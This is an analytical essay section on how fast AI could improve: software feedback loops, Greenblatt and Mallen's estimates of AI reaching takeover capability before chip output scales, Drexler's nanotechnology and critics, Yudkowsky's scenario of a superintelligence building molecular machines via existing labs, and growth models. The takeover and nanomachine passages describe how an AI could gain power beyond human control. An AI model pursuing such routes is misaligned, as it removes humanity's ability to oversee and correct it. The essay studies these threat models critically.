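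The normal pace in the table covers software only. When chip improvements are included, effective compute now grows a thousandfold in about three years. The example therefore fits about three years of ordinary progress into 1.4 years, starting from an AI that can already do all AI research. That could be enough to turn a manageable system into a dangerous one before governments respond, although the equation doesn't specify where the threshold lies.

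The result depends heavily on the tenfold initial speed-up. The thousandfold gain takes 2.7 years with a fivefold speed-up and 6.8 years with a twofold one, which is slightly longer than at the normal pace. The assumption about compute also matters, because a ceiling of 5.7 times the present pace would make a tenfold speed-up impossible.

The result also depends on r staying fairly close to 1. If r is 0.5, the thousandfold gain takes 5.6 years even with the tenfold speed-up. The normal growth rate may also be too high, because it comes from years when training runs were growing. Forethought estimates a doubling every 13 months for runs of a fixed size, which would lengthen the 1.4 years to 2.3 and the 6.3 years to 10.8.

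### Greenblatt's argument about takeover

Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen applied similar reasoning to takeover in their essay, asking whether a developer could build AI capable of taking over before AI labour had raised chip production more than tenfold above its existing trend. Expanding production that much would take time, make AI's power obvious to everyone, and give other companies and governments influence. For instance, if ASML's machines were essential to the expansion, the Netherlands could demand a say in how developers used AI.

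A software explosion is one way to avoid that stage, but Greenblatt and Mallen list others:

- Automation could speed up software progress once, by enough to reach the dangerous level, as in the example above.
- Ordinary progress could be fast enough when AI nears that level.
- A developer could buy many more of the chips that existing factories make.
- A major discovery could open up a series of easy improvements, as reasoning models did in 2024.
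- Secrecy or regulation could hold back competitors, so the leader could afford to go more slowly.

Greenblatt and Mallen estimate a 75% chance that this would be feasible, provided that AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040, and about a 60% chance that it would happen. Both estimates assume that chip production can keep growing at its usual rate and that factories can switch from phone chips to AI chips. With no new chips, the first and fourth routes would remain, but the third would disappear and the second would be weaker. A developer might also lack the chips to run enough copies for a takeover.

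One commenter objected that AI has improved because hardware, spending and algorithms all grew together. The commenter argued that algorithms have always advanced faster than chip production, so past progress already reflects this, and saw no reason for algorithms to pull far ahead just as AI became capable of takeover. Greenblatt replied by arguing for software acceleration, which he considered about 50% likely to be feasible. He estimated that algorithms had improved 3- to 4-fold a year while the effective labour behind them grew 1.6-fold and hardware 4-fold.

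Another commenter found a mistake in Greenblatt's calculation. After correction, the measure equivalent to r was 0.9 if algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, and 0.99 if they improved fourfold. Greenblatt accepted the correction but added that better algorithms also make AI more capable, so doubling efficiency might be worth quadrupling labour. That would double both results and put them well above 1. The case for acceleration therefore depended on a rough guess about the value of greater capability. A one-time speed-up doesn't require the measure to exceed 1, but AI labour would still have to raise the pace substantially without extra hardware. The first commenter's reading of the trend casts doubt on that too.

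Greenblatt and Mallen counted an AI as takeover-capable if it had more than a 25% chance of taking over, perhaps with human partners, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. A commenter objected that present AI might already qualify, since a company or country with a permanent monopoly on AI development would eventually have an enormous advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was problematic and suggested calling an AI takeover-capable once human institutions could no longer prevent a takeover through plausible action within a few months. This excludes a developer that is still years away from overwhelming power. The commenter doubted that this boundary was clear either, because a country determined to build powerful AI could move its factories and data centres underground, and other governments might only be able to delay it.

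## Nanotechnology as a measure of what is physically possible

Molecular manufacturing means using programmable machines to build products by guiding molecules into chosen positions. Nobody has built such a machine, but a general-purpose molecular factory could in principle keep an AI's chips powered and repaired if the AI took control without human allies. Calculations of what such a factory could make also show how far today's technology, including computing, is from the limits of physics.

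Most of those calculations come from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer. People have used his work to support three claims:

- Living cells prove that molecular machines are possible.
- Machines much stronger and faster than those in cells are possible.
- A superior intelligence could design and build such machines soon, using existing laboratories.

These claims need different evidence, and most of Drexler's concerns the second.

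### Drexler's proposal

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that machines could build smaller machines, which could build smaller ones still, down to the size of molecules. Chip-making also works downwards from larger things, but it handles atoms in bulk, so irregularities appear as the parts shrink. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting with molecules instead, in three stages:

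1. Chemists design new proteins, and bacteria make them. Proteins with matching surfaces join up by themselves in water. For instance, the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, can assemble itself in a test tube from more than 50 protein molecules.
2. Machines built from these proteins hold other molecules in exact positions, so that a reaction takes place at one chosen spot.
3. The protein machines build a second generation from stiffer materials, in which strong bonds link the atoms in three dimensions, as in diamond. These machines could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

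In 1981 chemists could not predict how a natural protein folds, which seemed to rule out the first stage. Drexler answered that an engineer needs only some proteins to fold predictably. There are about 10^1300 possible proteins 1,000 amino acids long. If only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would still be 10^600 to choose from. By 1988 he could cite alpha-4, a protein that chemists had designed from scratch even though they still could not predict how natural proteins fold. It was more than twice as stable as typical natural proteins of its size.

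Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced nanotechnology to the public. It centers on the assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares to an industrial robot that holds and positions reactive molecules. *Engines of Creation* also warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler considers his analysis of free-moving assemblers less certain than his later work on factories.

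Drexler's later technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), replaces the roaming assemblers with a desktop factory. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and the machinery sorts them and joins them into tiny parts. Larger machines then assemble those parts into bigger ones, through ten stages in all, to make a product weighing about a kilogram.

### How fast a molecular factory could work

Small machines can work quickly because their parts travel shorter distances. If a metre-long arm swings back and forth once a second, an arm a million times shorter can do so a million times a second with its tip moving at the same speed. Drexler estimated that each device could carry out more than a million assembly operations per second and that a factory could make a kilogram of products in under 10^4 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

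A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a single device placing them one at a time, at a million per second, would take 1.6 trillion years. To finish in 10^4 seconds, the factory needs 5 × 10^15 devices working at once. The arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, and if those were all carbon, 5 × 10^15 arms would weigh 0.4 grams, a small part of the factory.

The factory could also make another factory. If a one-kilogram factory and its descendants doubled their mass every 10^4 seconds, they would reach a billion tonnes in under five days. But Drexler calculated that each kilogram would give off about 1.1 kilowatts of heat, so a billion tonnes would give off heat at about 60 times the rate at which humanity now uses energy. The factories would therefore run short of energy, raw materials or cooling long before they reached that mass.

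Some of the most striking figures are for single components, such as Drexler's tiny electric motors, which would convert more than 10^15 watts per cubic metre. At that rate, 100 cubic metres of them could handle as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *More energy*, Drexler adds that even one cubic metre presumably could not be cooled well enough to run continuously.

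### Drexler's computers and the Landauer limit

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) checks the main figures in *Nanosystems* and compares several with those of modern chips. The last figure for present chips in the table is for Nvidia's H100, which draws up to 700 watts.

| Quantity | Drexler's figure | Present chips |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of a logic gate | 10^-26 cubic metres | At least 10^-23 cubic metres |
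| Time to switch | 0.1 nanoseconds | Picoseconds, so faster |
| Energy lost per switch | Below 10^-21 joules | About 10^-18 joules |
| Work per joule | 10^16 instructions | 3 × 10^12 simple 8-bit operations |

Drexler's gates are slower because they are mechanical. Rods slide past one another, and a knob on one rod can block the next. He chose this design, which is not meant to be the best computer possible, because its behaviour is easier to calculate than that of electronics on the same scale, where quantum effects complicate the analysis.

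The Landauer limit is the least energy that a computer must release as heat to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Present gates use about 350 times as much, so they still have room to improve.

Drexler's gates would use less energy than the Landauer limit, which applies only to erasing information. A computer can keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run the calculation backwards to its starting point, erasing almost nothing. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that an ordinary design erases between 0.1 and 1 bit per gate in each cycle, while a reversible one might erase fewer than one in 10,000. However, a reversible machine must run slowly to save the most energy. Drexler's figure for a whole computer is less extreme.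 At 10^16 instructions per joule, each instruction uses 10^-16 joules, enough to erase about 35,000 bits.

Heat would limit the size of such a computer more than the speed of its gates. *Nanomedicine* calculates that Drexler's logic, packed solid, would produce a million watts per cubic centimetre. The cooling system in *Nanosystems* could remove only 100,000 watts, which would allow a cubic centimetre to perform 10^21 instructions per second. OpenAI's chips, one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, could together perform about 3.5 × 10^21 simple operations per second at the end of 2025. Instructions and simple operations are not equivalent, but the comparison shows how much better than present chips a computer might be. Even if Drexler was too optimistic by a factor of a thousand, a litre of this machinery would rival OpenAI's entire collection.

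In 1981 Drexler estimated that a cube 0.1 micrometres wide could hold a bit or perform a logic operation, which gives 10^15 elements per cubic centimetre, or 10^10 per square centimetre in a single layer. Chips have already reached that single-layer density. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 8 square centimetres, although each gate needs several transistors. The rest of the advantage of Drexler's computer comes from having 100,000 such layers.

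### Calculating what nobody can build

Drexler calls his method "theoretical applied science". Unlike ordinary engineers, who look for the best design they can build with the tools they have, he asks whether physics allows at least one working design, whatever tools it would take to build. He uses cautious assumptions and wide safety margins, so a real machine should perform at least as well as he calculates, which makes his results a lower bound on what is possible.

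An analysis of what is physically possible can be right long before anyone can build the machine it describes. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of space travel by rocket in 1903, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957. His analysis was right, but no one could have used it to predict that the wait would be 54 years.

A lower bound is reliable only if the calculation includes everything that could make the machine fail. Rintamaki found that Drexler's mathematics mostly held up, but reported that later work on mechanical computers revealed kinds of friction Drexler had not included. Drexler's safety margins may cover some of this extra friction. But if he missed one important effect, he may have missed others, and only experiments can rule them out.

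### What cells prove

The human body contains more than a sextillion (10^21) proteins, and a ribosome made each of them, as Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* points out. Cells also have motors, pumps and cables, and a genetic program that controls what they build. This proves that molecular machines can exist and can manufacture complicated things in enormous numbers.

The existence of cells does not show that Drexler's machines would work, because cells work differently. At the scale of a protein, water molecules constantly jostle everything. Cells use this motion to bring molecules together and to change their shapes. Drexler's factory would instead hold every part on a fixed path, as a car factory does. In an interview reported in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Richard Jones, a physicist who writes about nanotechnology, accepts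 cells as an existence proof for nanotechnology. But he thinks that scaling mechanical engineering down to atoms will be much harder than many of Drexler's followers believe.

Drexler argued that cells should not be the limit, because evolution can only reach designs through small steps, each of which has to survive, so it misses many that would work. Bone is weaker than graphite composite, and nerves carry signals more slowly than wires. This is good evidence that molecular machines could be better than those in cells in some respects. It doesn't establish whether a factory made of diamond-like parts is possible, because a strong material still has to be made into bearings, motors and tools that work together.

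### Can a machine make molecules react as intended?

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assembler was impossible. He said an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction, and the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. He also said they would be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

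*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men argued about whether such machines are possible. Drexler replied to Smalley that none of his designs had fingers for gripping individual atoms. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms in each would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, also work without fingers.

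Smalley then asked whether the assembler would use enzymes. If so, he said, it would need water, and could not make steel, silicon or most other materials used in modern technology. If not, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that nobody knew how to do. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Instead, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and keeping them apart at all other times would prevent most unwanted reactions. With suitable molecules, he expected millions of reliable reactions per second.

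In his last letter, Smalley compared using mechanical force to make molecules react as desired to trying to make two people fall in love by pushing them together. He said a reaction would happen, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. In 2003, a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back, which showed that a tool can let go of an atom. Smalley also overstated the need for water. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council describes enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures outside the normal range for life, and a protein complex in photosynthesis that works outside an ordinary watery environment.

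But we still don't know how long Smalley's list is. A factory needs a set of reactions that work together, including some that prepare its tools for reuse. Drexler supported his answer with calculations, and neither he nor Smalley could point to experiments that would settle the question.

### Friction, noise and dirt

Richard Jones's objections focused on whether nanomachines would keep running. Freitas and Merkle called these objections research challenges, "not showstoppers", in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008). Jones answered their arguments one by one in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, on his blog Soft Machines.

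Proteins in the body stick to surfaces, including diamond, and could jam a tiny machine. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle proposed sealing the moving parts inside a housing. Jones replied that sealing works for a computer chip because only electrical signals need to get in and out. A medical robot has to exchange molecules with its surroundings, and he had seen no convincing design for an opening that admits only the right molecules. A desktop factory would avoid the body's proteins but would have to solve a similar problem where its raw materials come in.

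Freitas and Merkle pointed to experiments in which two rigid crystals slid over each other with almost no friction because their atoms did not line up. Jones accepted these results but noted that a diamond part only a few atoms thick is much less rigid than a large crystal. At room temperature it would wobble, which could turn useful motion into heat. He asked for simulations of complete moving parts.

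The atoms on the surface of a very small diamond can rearrange. Freitas and Merkle said most tiny diamonds stay stable if other atoms cap their loose bonds, but Jones cited a simulation in which diamonds 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres wide rearranged anyway. Stability depends on size and shape, so designers would have to check each part.

Freitas and Merkle added that diamond machinery had not yet had years of intense research, so the lack of results proved little. Jones disagreed, because scientists around the world had been moving single atoms since 1990. But he conceded that none of his objections "amounts to a proof of physical impossibility". The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that wanted to build such a factory, describes its own list of unsolved problems as "almost certainly incomplete".

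Richard Jones set out the main problems in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. In a later Foresight Institute interview, he said that new design software had helped with stability, noise and friction until about 2008, but that he knew of no progress on designing a motor or on letting molecules in and out.

### The National Research Council's review

*A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's assessment for the US Congress, examined self-assembly, in which parts join up by themselves, as the proteins of a ribosome do. The report found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices, but that errors would stop it from making very complex ones. If each joint has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, an object with a million joints will be perfect 37% of the time, but one with ten million will be perfect only once in about 22,000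 attempts. Making a complex product therefore requires finding and replacing bad parts along the way, as cells and factories do.

The committee also chose to consider Drexler's factories. It found that his arguments used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but "does not tell one how to build it". The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such factories, or the best way to build them. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory experimentally.

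Supporters took the National Academies report as encouragement. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* emphasised the call for experiments. That is a fair reading, but the committee did not endorse Drexler's numbers. Given its verdict, the claim that much stronger machines are possible remains a serious hypothesis with good theoretical but very little experimental support.

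### Yudkowsky's lower bound

Yudkowsky uses molecular manufacturing to argue that a superintelligent AI could become dangerous without armies or factories of its own. In his scenario, the AI works out how to use existing laboratory services to make simple molecular machines, then uses those machines to make better ones. It would soon have physical power that did not depend on human industry. He offers the scenario as a lower bound rather than a prediction, meaning that a real superintelligence would do at least this well and would probably find something better that people have not thought of.

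This protects the argument from some criticism. If one design for a molecular machine fails, the AI could use another design or a different technology. The essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* compares Yudkowsky's scenario with the state of nanotechnology research, but its writer says that it tests only this method and does not debunk the risk from AI as a whole. Several of the dangers described earlier need no new physical technology.

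But Drexler's lower bound is on what a finished factory could do, while Yudkowsky needs one on how quickly an AI could get such a factory, starting from today's laboratories. *Nanosystems* gives no figure for that. A factory that could copy itself in three hours might still take fifty years to invent. We can't work out the time from cells either, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years or more to produce them and worked without any understanding of chemistry.

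Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* reports that in 2005 Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025. He got the timing wrong, but his forecast was about human researchers, and Yudkowsky would say that a superintelligence could do much better. How much better depends on how many experiments it would need.

### Why experiments could slow a superintelligence

Suppose an invention takes n rounds of work. In each round, researchers spend a time d on design and a time e on making and testing the result. The total time is

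T = n(d + e).

If the project takes 200 rounds, each with three weeks of design and one week in the laboratory, it lasts 800 weeks, or about 15 years. An AI that designed everything instantly would still need 200 weeks for laboratory work. To finish in 20 weeks, it would also have to learn enough from each test to need only 20 rounds. Running many tests at once helps only when none of them depends on another's result.

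Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires n to be very small. A superintelligence could probably reduce n a lot by learning more from each result than people do, rereading all the experiments ever published, and simulating many designs before making any. It could also follow Drexler's advice and choose designs whose behavior is easy to predict.

Simulation works much better for some parts of the problem than for others. Exact quantum calculations are impractical for all but very small systems, so chemists use approximations, and small errors in these can matter a great deal. Suppose two molecules can react in a right way and a wrong way, and the wrong way has to overcome an energy barrier that is higher by G. The chance of the wrong reaction is then roughly

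e^(−G/RT),

where R is the gas constant. At room temperature, RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. If G is 16.5 in the same units, about one reaction in a trillion goes wrong. If the simulation has overestimated G by 5, the true rate is over 4,000 times higher, or about one in 200 million.

A careful designer can allow for this with a safety margin. If the simulation might be wrong by 5, the designer can look for a reaction where the simulated G is at least 21.5. So Drexler didn't need perfect simulations, and an AI wouldn't either. But a safety margin only covers failures the designer has thought of, and the extra friction in Drexler's computers shows how easy it is to miss one.

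The book's chapters on modelling left Rintamaki, who wants molecular manufacturing to succeed, less convinced that an AI could solve these problems by computation alone. He expects AI models of molecules to improve greatly, but thinks a machine large enough to see would have so many parts that building it would take serious experiments and repeated testing. In a debate he cites, Yudkowsky compared the problem of getting started to protein folding and suggested that the results of past experiments might be enough for an AI to solve it.

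Protein folding is evidence both that AI can replace a very large number of experiments and that it needs data from experiments to do so. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, a problem chemists had been unable to solve for fifty years. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Rintamaki found only a handful of published experiments relevant to machines that position reactive molecules, so no similar collection exists for them. A superintelligence might need less data than AlphaFold, but it would probably have to collect some of it.

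Chan and colleagues reach a similarly mixed conclusion. They list large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades, but warn that even AI that surpasses humans in general may not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for special materials take time.

The delay could also shrink as the work went on. The first molecular machines would come from ordinary laboratories, where a test may take days. If those machines could carry out and check reactions themselves, later tests might take seconds. Most of the waiting would then come early, while the AI still depended on people and their equipment. Nobody knows whether that stage would last weeks or decades, so the claim that an AI could build these machines soon is much less certain than the claim that they are possible.

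An AI improving itself on fixed chips could still use better software to speed up the design work and the simulations, but it could not make a protein fold, a crystal grow or a delivery arrive any sooner. The time these steps take would be a different kind of limit from computing hardware.

### Molecular engineering in 2026

Molecular technology has advanced a lot since 1981, mostly in ways that resemble biology. A July 2026 update to the web page *Nanotechnology* (1995) notes that even researchers inspired by Drexler have ended up working on wet, chemical projects rather than rigid, mechanical ones. The writer, who once found Drexler's vision convincing, does not attribute this to researchers lacking intelligence or open-mindedness.

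**DNA structures** are a good example. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology showed how to fold a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape by adding about 200 short strands that hold it in place. In 2018 researchers in Munich built an arm from folded DNA and used an electric field to point it in a chosen direction within a fraction of a second. These objects assemble themselves in water and can hold other molecules in planned positions. But they are soft, and nobody has used them to build diamond-like parts.

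**Placing single atoms** is closer to what Drexler had in mind, but much further from manufacturing. IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1990, at four degrees above absolute zero. In 2004 scientists in Australia put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. Rintamaki divides the road to a molecular factory into five steps:

1. Cause a chemical reaction by mechanical positioning.
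2. Build a three-dimensional structure that way.
3. Build a motor.
4. Build an assembler.
5. Make an object large enough to see.

By 2024 researchers had taken the first step many times, but Rintamaki reported no one who had completed the second. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a set of tools for building diamond, but he found no published experiment that directly followed up on it.

Chip-makers are also approaching the atomic scale by shrinking the features they print. The National Research Council calculated in 2006 that if the smallest features kept halving in size about every five years, industry would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years. Wires were then 90 nanometres wide. The most advanced chips of 2024 had wires spaced 24 nanometres apart, centre to centre, which makes each about 12 nanometres wide. Wire width therefore halved roughly every six years, slightly slower than in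 the Council's example. Even a factory that could print atom-sized patterns on flat silicon could not build arbitrary objects.

AI protein design has advanced fastest and is the part of Drexler's 1981 plan that has worked best. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. His group and others now use AI to propose a protein's shape and a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. Many are meant to attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus.

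Many designs still fail in the laboratory, though making several at once can save rounds of testing. If each design has an independent 10% chance of working, a laboratory that makes 20 at once has about an 88% chance of getting at least one that works, but it still has to make them to find out which one. For a machine with ten different parts, the chance that ten untested designs would all work is one in ten billion, so the laboratory would have to test the parts separately before putting them together. Attaching to a target is one of the simplest things a protein can do. Drexler's plan also needs proteins that move on command, hold reacting molecules in place and build machines stiffer than themselves, and no one has yet made a protein machine that can do all of this.

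## What better hardware adds, and how the two paths differ

If software improvements on existing chips ran out, AI could still advance by designing better chips and building more of them. The delay would depend on which part of the chip industry had to change.

### From a new design to a working data centre

Google designed, tested and installed its first AI chip in 15 months, which was unusually quick. Nvidia announced the design behind the H100 in March 2022 and its successor two years later, then moved to a yearly schedule. AI could shorten design work, since most of it is thinking and simulation. Manufacturing is harder to speed up. A wafer, the disc of silicon that becomes dozens of chips, goes through more than a thousand steps and typically spends three months or longer in the factory. If AI cut the design time from two years to two weeks, the first chips would still be more than three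 months away.

A new chip design also improves only the chips that factories make from then on. Suppose a developer has a million chips and buys another 500,000 each year. If the new chips are four times as fast, after a year the developer has the equivalent of 3 million old chips instead of 1.5 million, so the fourfold improvement has only doubled its compute. A fourfold improvement in software would work on every chip as soon as the developer installed it.

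This delay is fairly short at present because the stock of chips is growing so fast. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. At least half of that compute is therefore less than seven months old, and a better chip design could make up most of the stock within about a year.

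Better chip-printing machines take far longer to develop. ASML delivered the first prototypes of its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest features on today's leading chips, in 2006. Chip-makers began mass production with them around 2019. Building a factory takes years even when the machines exist. TSMC started work on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. A similar factory in Taiwan, where experienced builders and suppliers are nearby, takes about two years.

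Many new chip factories would also need more chipmaking machines. ASML sold 26 extreme ultraviolet machines in 2019 and 53 in 2023, roughly doubling its sales in four years. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take about 13 years. ASML could have expanded faster, since it was only meeting the demand it expected, and robots might one day speed up the work. But each machine has more than 100,000 parts, many from specialised suppliers that would also have to expand.

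Compute has grown much faster than the supply of machines because chips have improved and factories have devoted a growing share of their output to AI chips. That share cannot exceed 100%, so growth would eventually depend on how fast the industry could improve its technology and build more factories.

### How far hardware could take AI

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (Forethought, 2025) estimated how likely each loop is to accelerate and how far it could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

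| What AI automates | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | 80% | 10^5 |
| Software and chip technology | 75% | 10^18 |
| All three | 90% | 10^23 |

The software figure is near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Chip technology could gain about two orders of magnitude with the present approach to making chips, and six if it approached the Landauer limit. Single gates in present chips use only about 350 times the minimum energy set by that limit, so the rest of the millionfold gain would have to come from using fewer switches and moving less data for each operation.

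Energy limits chip production. 100,000 one-gigawatt data centres would use more than five times as much power as humanity does now. Capturing the Sun's entire energy output would allow another nine orders of magnitude of growth.

The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, so chip production would accelerate if the robots also improved their own technology, as long as raw materials didn't become much harder to extract. Chip research has also given high returns, but those returns came from laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so AI labour alone would achieve less. The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

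Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day, roughly 100 times as fast as in recent years. They point out that fruit flies, each of which has a brain, can double in number within days. A fly's brain is therefore one kind of computer that can be copied very quickly. Chips are harder to copy at that speed because they must be able to run any program.

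### When two weak loops are strong together

Software and hardware research also help each other. Better software supplies more artificial researchers to design chips, and better chips can run more of them to improve software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a network of research fields produces "explosive" growth, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

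A version with only two fields, and with fixed spending and human staff, shows how this works. Let r_s be the returns to research effort, r, for software, and r_h the same measure for chips. Let f_s and f_h be the shares of the work that AI does in each field. If doubling the AI labour in a field multiplies its research effort by 2^f, progress accelerates when

f_s r_s + f_h r_h > 1.

Suppose f_s r_s and f_h r_h are both 0.6. If chips cannot improve, an initial doubling of effective compute leads to another 0.6 of a doubling from better software, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on. The series adds up to only 2.5 doublings, including the first. Hardware progress would fade in the same way if software could not improve. If both can improve, the initial doubling leads to 1.2 more doublings, then 1.44, and each round is larger than the last.

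The same sum can be done with estimates from past research. Ho and Whitfill's corrected r for language models was 0.63, and Davidson's r for graphics chips was about 5. If AI did all the software research, it would have to do only about 7.5% of the chip research to bring the total to 1, since 0.63 + 0.075 × 5 is just over 1. That share could be lower because better chips would also allow more experiments, or higher because 5 may be an overestimate. Either way, a software loop too weak to accelerate by itself might accelerate with a small contribution from chip research. However, meeting the condition doesn't determine how soon the acceleration would come, and every improved chip has to be manufactured before it can be used.

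The full model also covers the rest of the economy. According to Davidson and colleagues, the economy's long-run growth rate doubles by the time AI does 8% of the tasks in every sector, and growth becomes explosive at 13%. Automating a task in chip research counts for several times as much as automating one in making goods, because past effort in chip research has produced such large gains. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

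These thresholds are low because the model sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so more work on one task can always make up for a shortage on another. A thousand times as much labour on 13% of tasks raises output about 2.5-fold, and a million times as much raises it sixfold. If ρ were −0.4, the estimate from American factories, even unlimited labour on those tasks could raise output only about 1.4-fold. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks quickly enough. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth. The model is therefore better evidence that the loops strengthen one another than that growth would explode within six years.

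### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to transform the world mainly through the economy as a whole. Both worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They argue that investment can add machines but not workers, so each extra machine brings a smaller gain. If AI could replace workers, investment would add labor as well as machines.

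Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) expresses this as

Y = AK^β,

where Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, including those that run AI. Suppose β is 1, so that doubling the machines doubles output. If the economy invests a share s of its output and machines never wear out, K grows at the rate sA. With machines worth three years of output (A = 1/3) and a quarter of output invested, the economy doubles about every eight years. With machines worth one year of output and 70% invested, it doubles every year. If a larger economy also does more research and so raises A, growth keeps accelerating.

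*GATE* (2025), a simulation by Erdil, Besiroglu and others, links these steps. Investment buys chips, developers divide the compute between training AI and running it, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Research improves both hardware and software. Software progress is therefore one of several drivers of growth, and it uses chips that the wider economy pays for.

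Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research contributes less to growth than people assume. Past research and development accounts for only about a fifth of growth in output per worker, so AI that did every job would be worth much more than AI that did only research. This is a good argument about economic value, but it doesn't show how fast AI could improve. A developer could make its models far more capable within a few months while adding almost nothing to that year's economic output.

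In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu firmly rejected the idea of a sudden software jump. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* summarises their interview from that year: they expected AGI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible, but were convinced that the economy would one day double every year or two. In the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, Erdil explains that he was forecasting AI that could do literally everything a remote worker can. Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner.

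By November 2026 Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, had moved closer to his opponents. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040. He thought the evidence was too weak to be highly confident in a software explosion that might bring ten years of progress in six months, and he put the chance of one in the next three years at 10–20%.

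Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would take over all AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. He expected present weaknesses, such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly as research sped up. He and Erdil agreed that their estimates did not differ hugely, and that even Erdil's lower estimate was high enough to require a serious plan. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence, while Erdil predicted AI that could beat any game on Steam, an online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

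Patel, who hosted the debate, had recently moved closer to Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His evidence includes METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows progress.

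Erdil's 10–20% estimate is less sceptical than it looks, because it has to allow for the chance that AI won't be able to do all AI research by late 2029. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of about a 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year applies only once AI can do that. If Erdil thought AI had an even chance of getting that far by late 2029, his estimate would imply a 20–40% chance of an explosion afterwards. Some of his disagreement with Kokotajlo may therefore be about when AI will take over research, rather than what would happen next.

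### A software jump compared with broad progress

Kurzweil expected AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing to advance together, and the economy that Erdil and Besiroglu describe would improve almost as broadly. Such progress could be very fast, since an economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. But the progress would start slowly, because factories, power stations and robots take time to build. In Forethought's gradual scenario, AI at first improves at about the pace of 2020–2024 and only later reaches doublings within months. A software jump could reach that speed soon after AI took over research.

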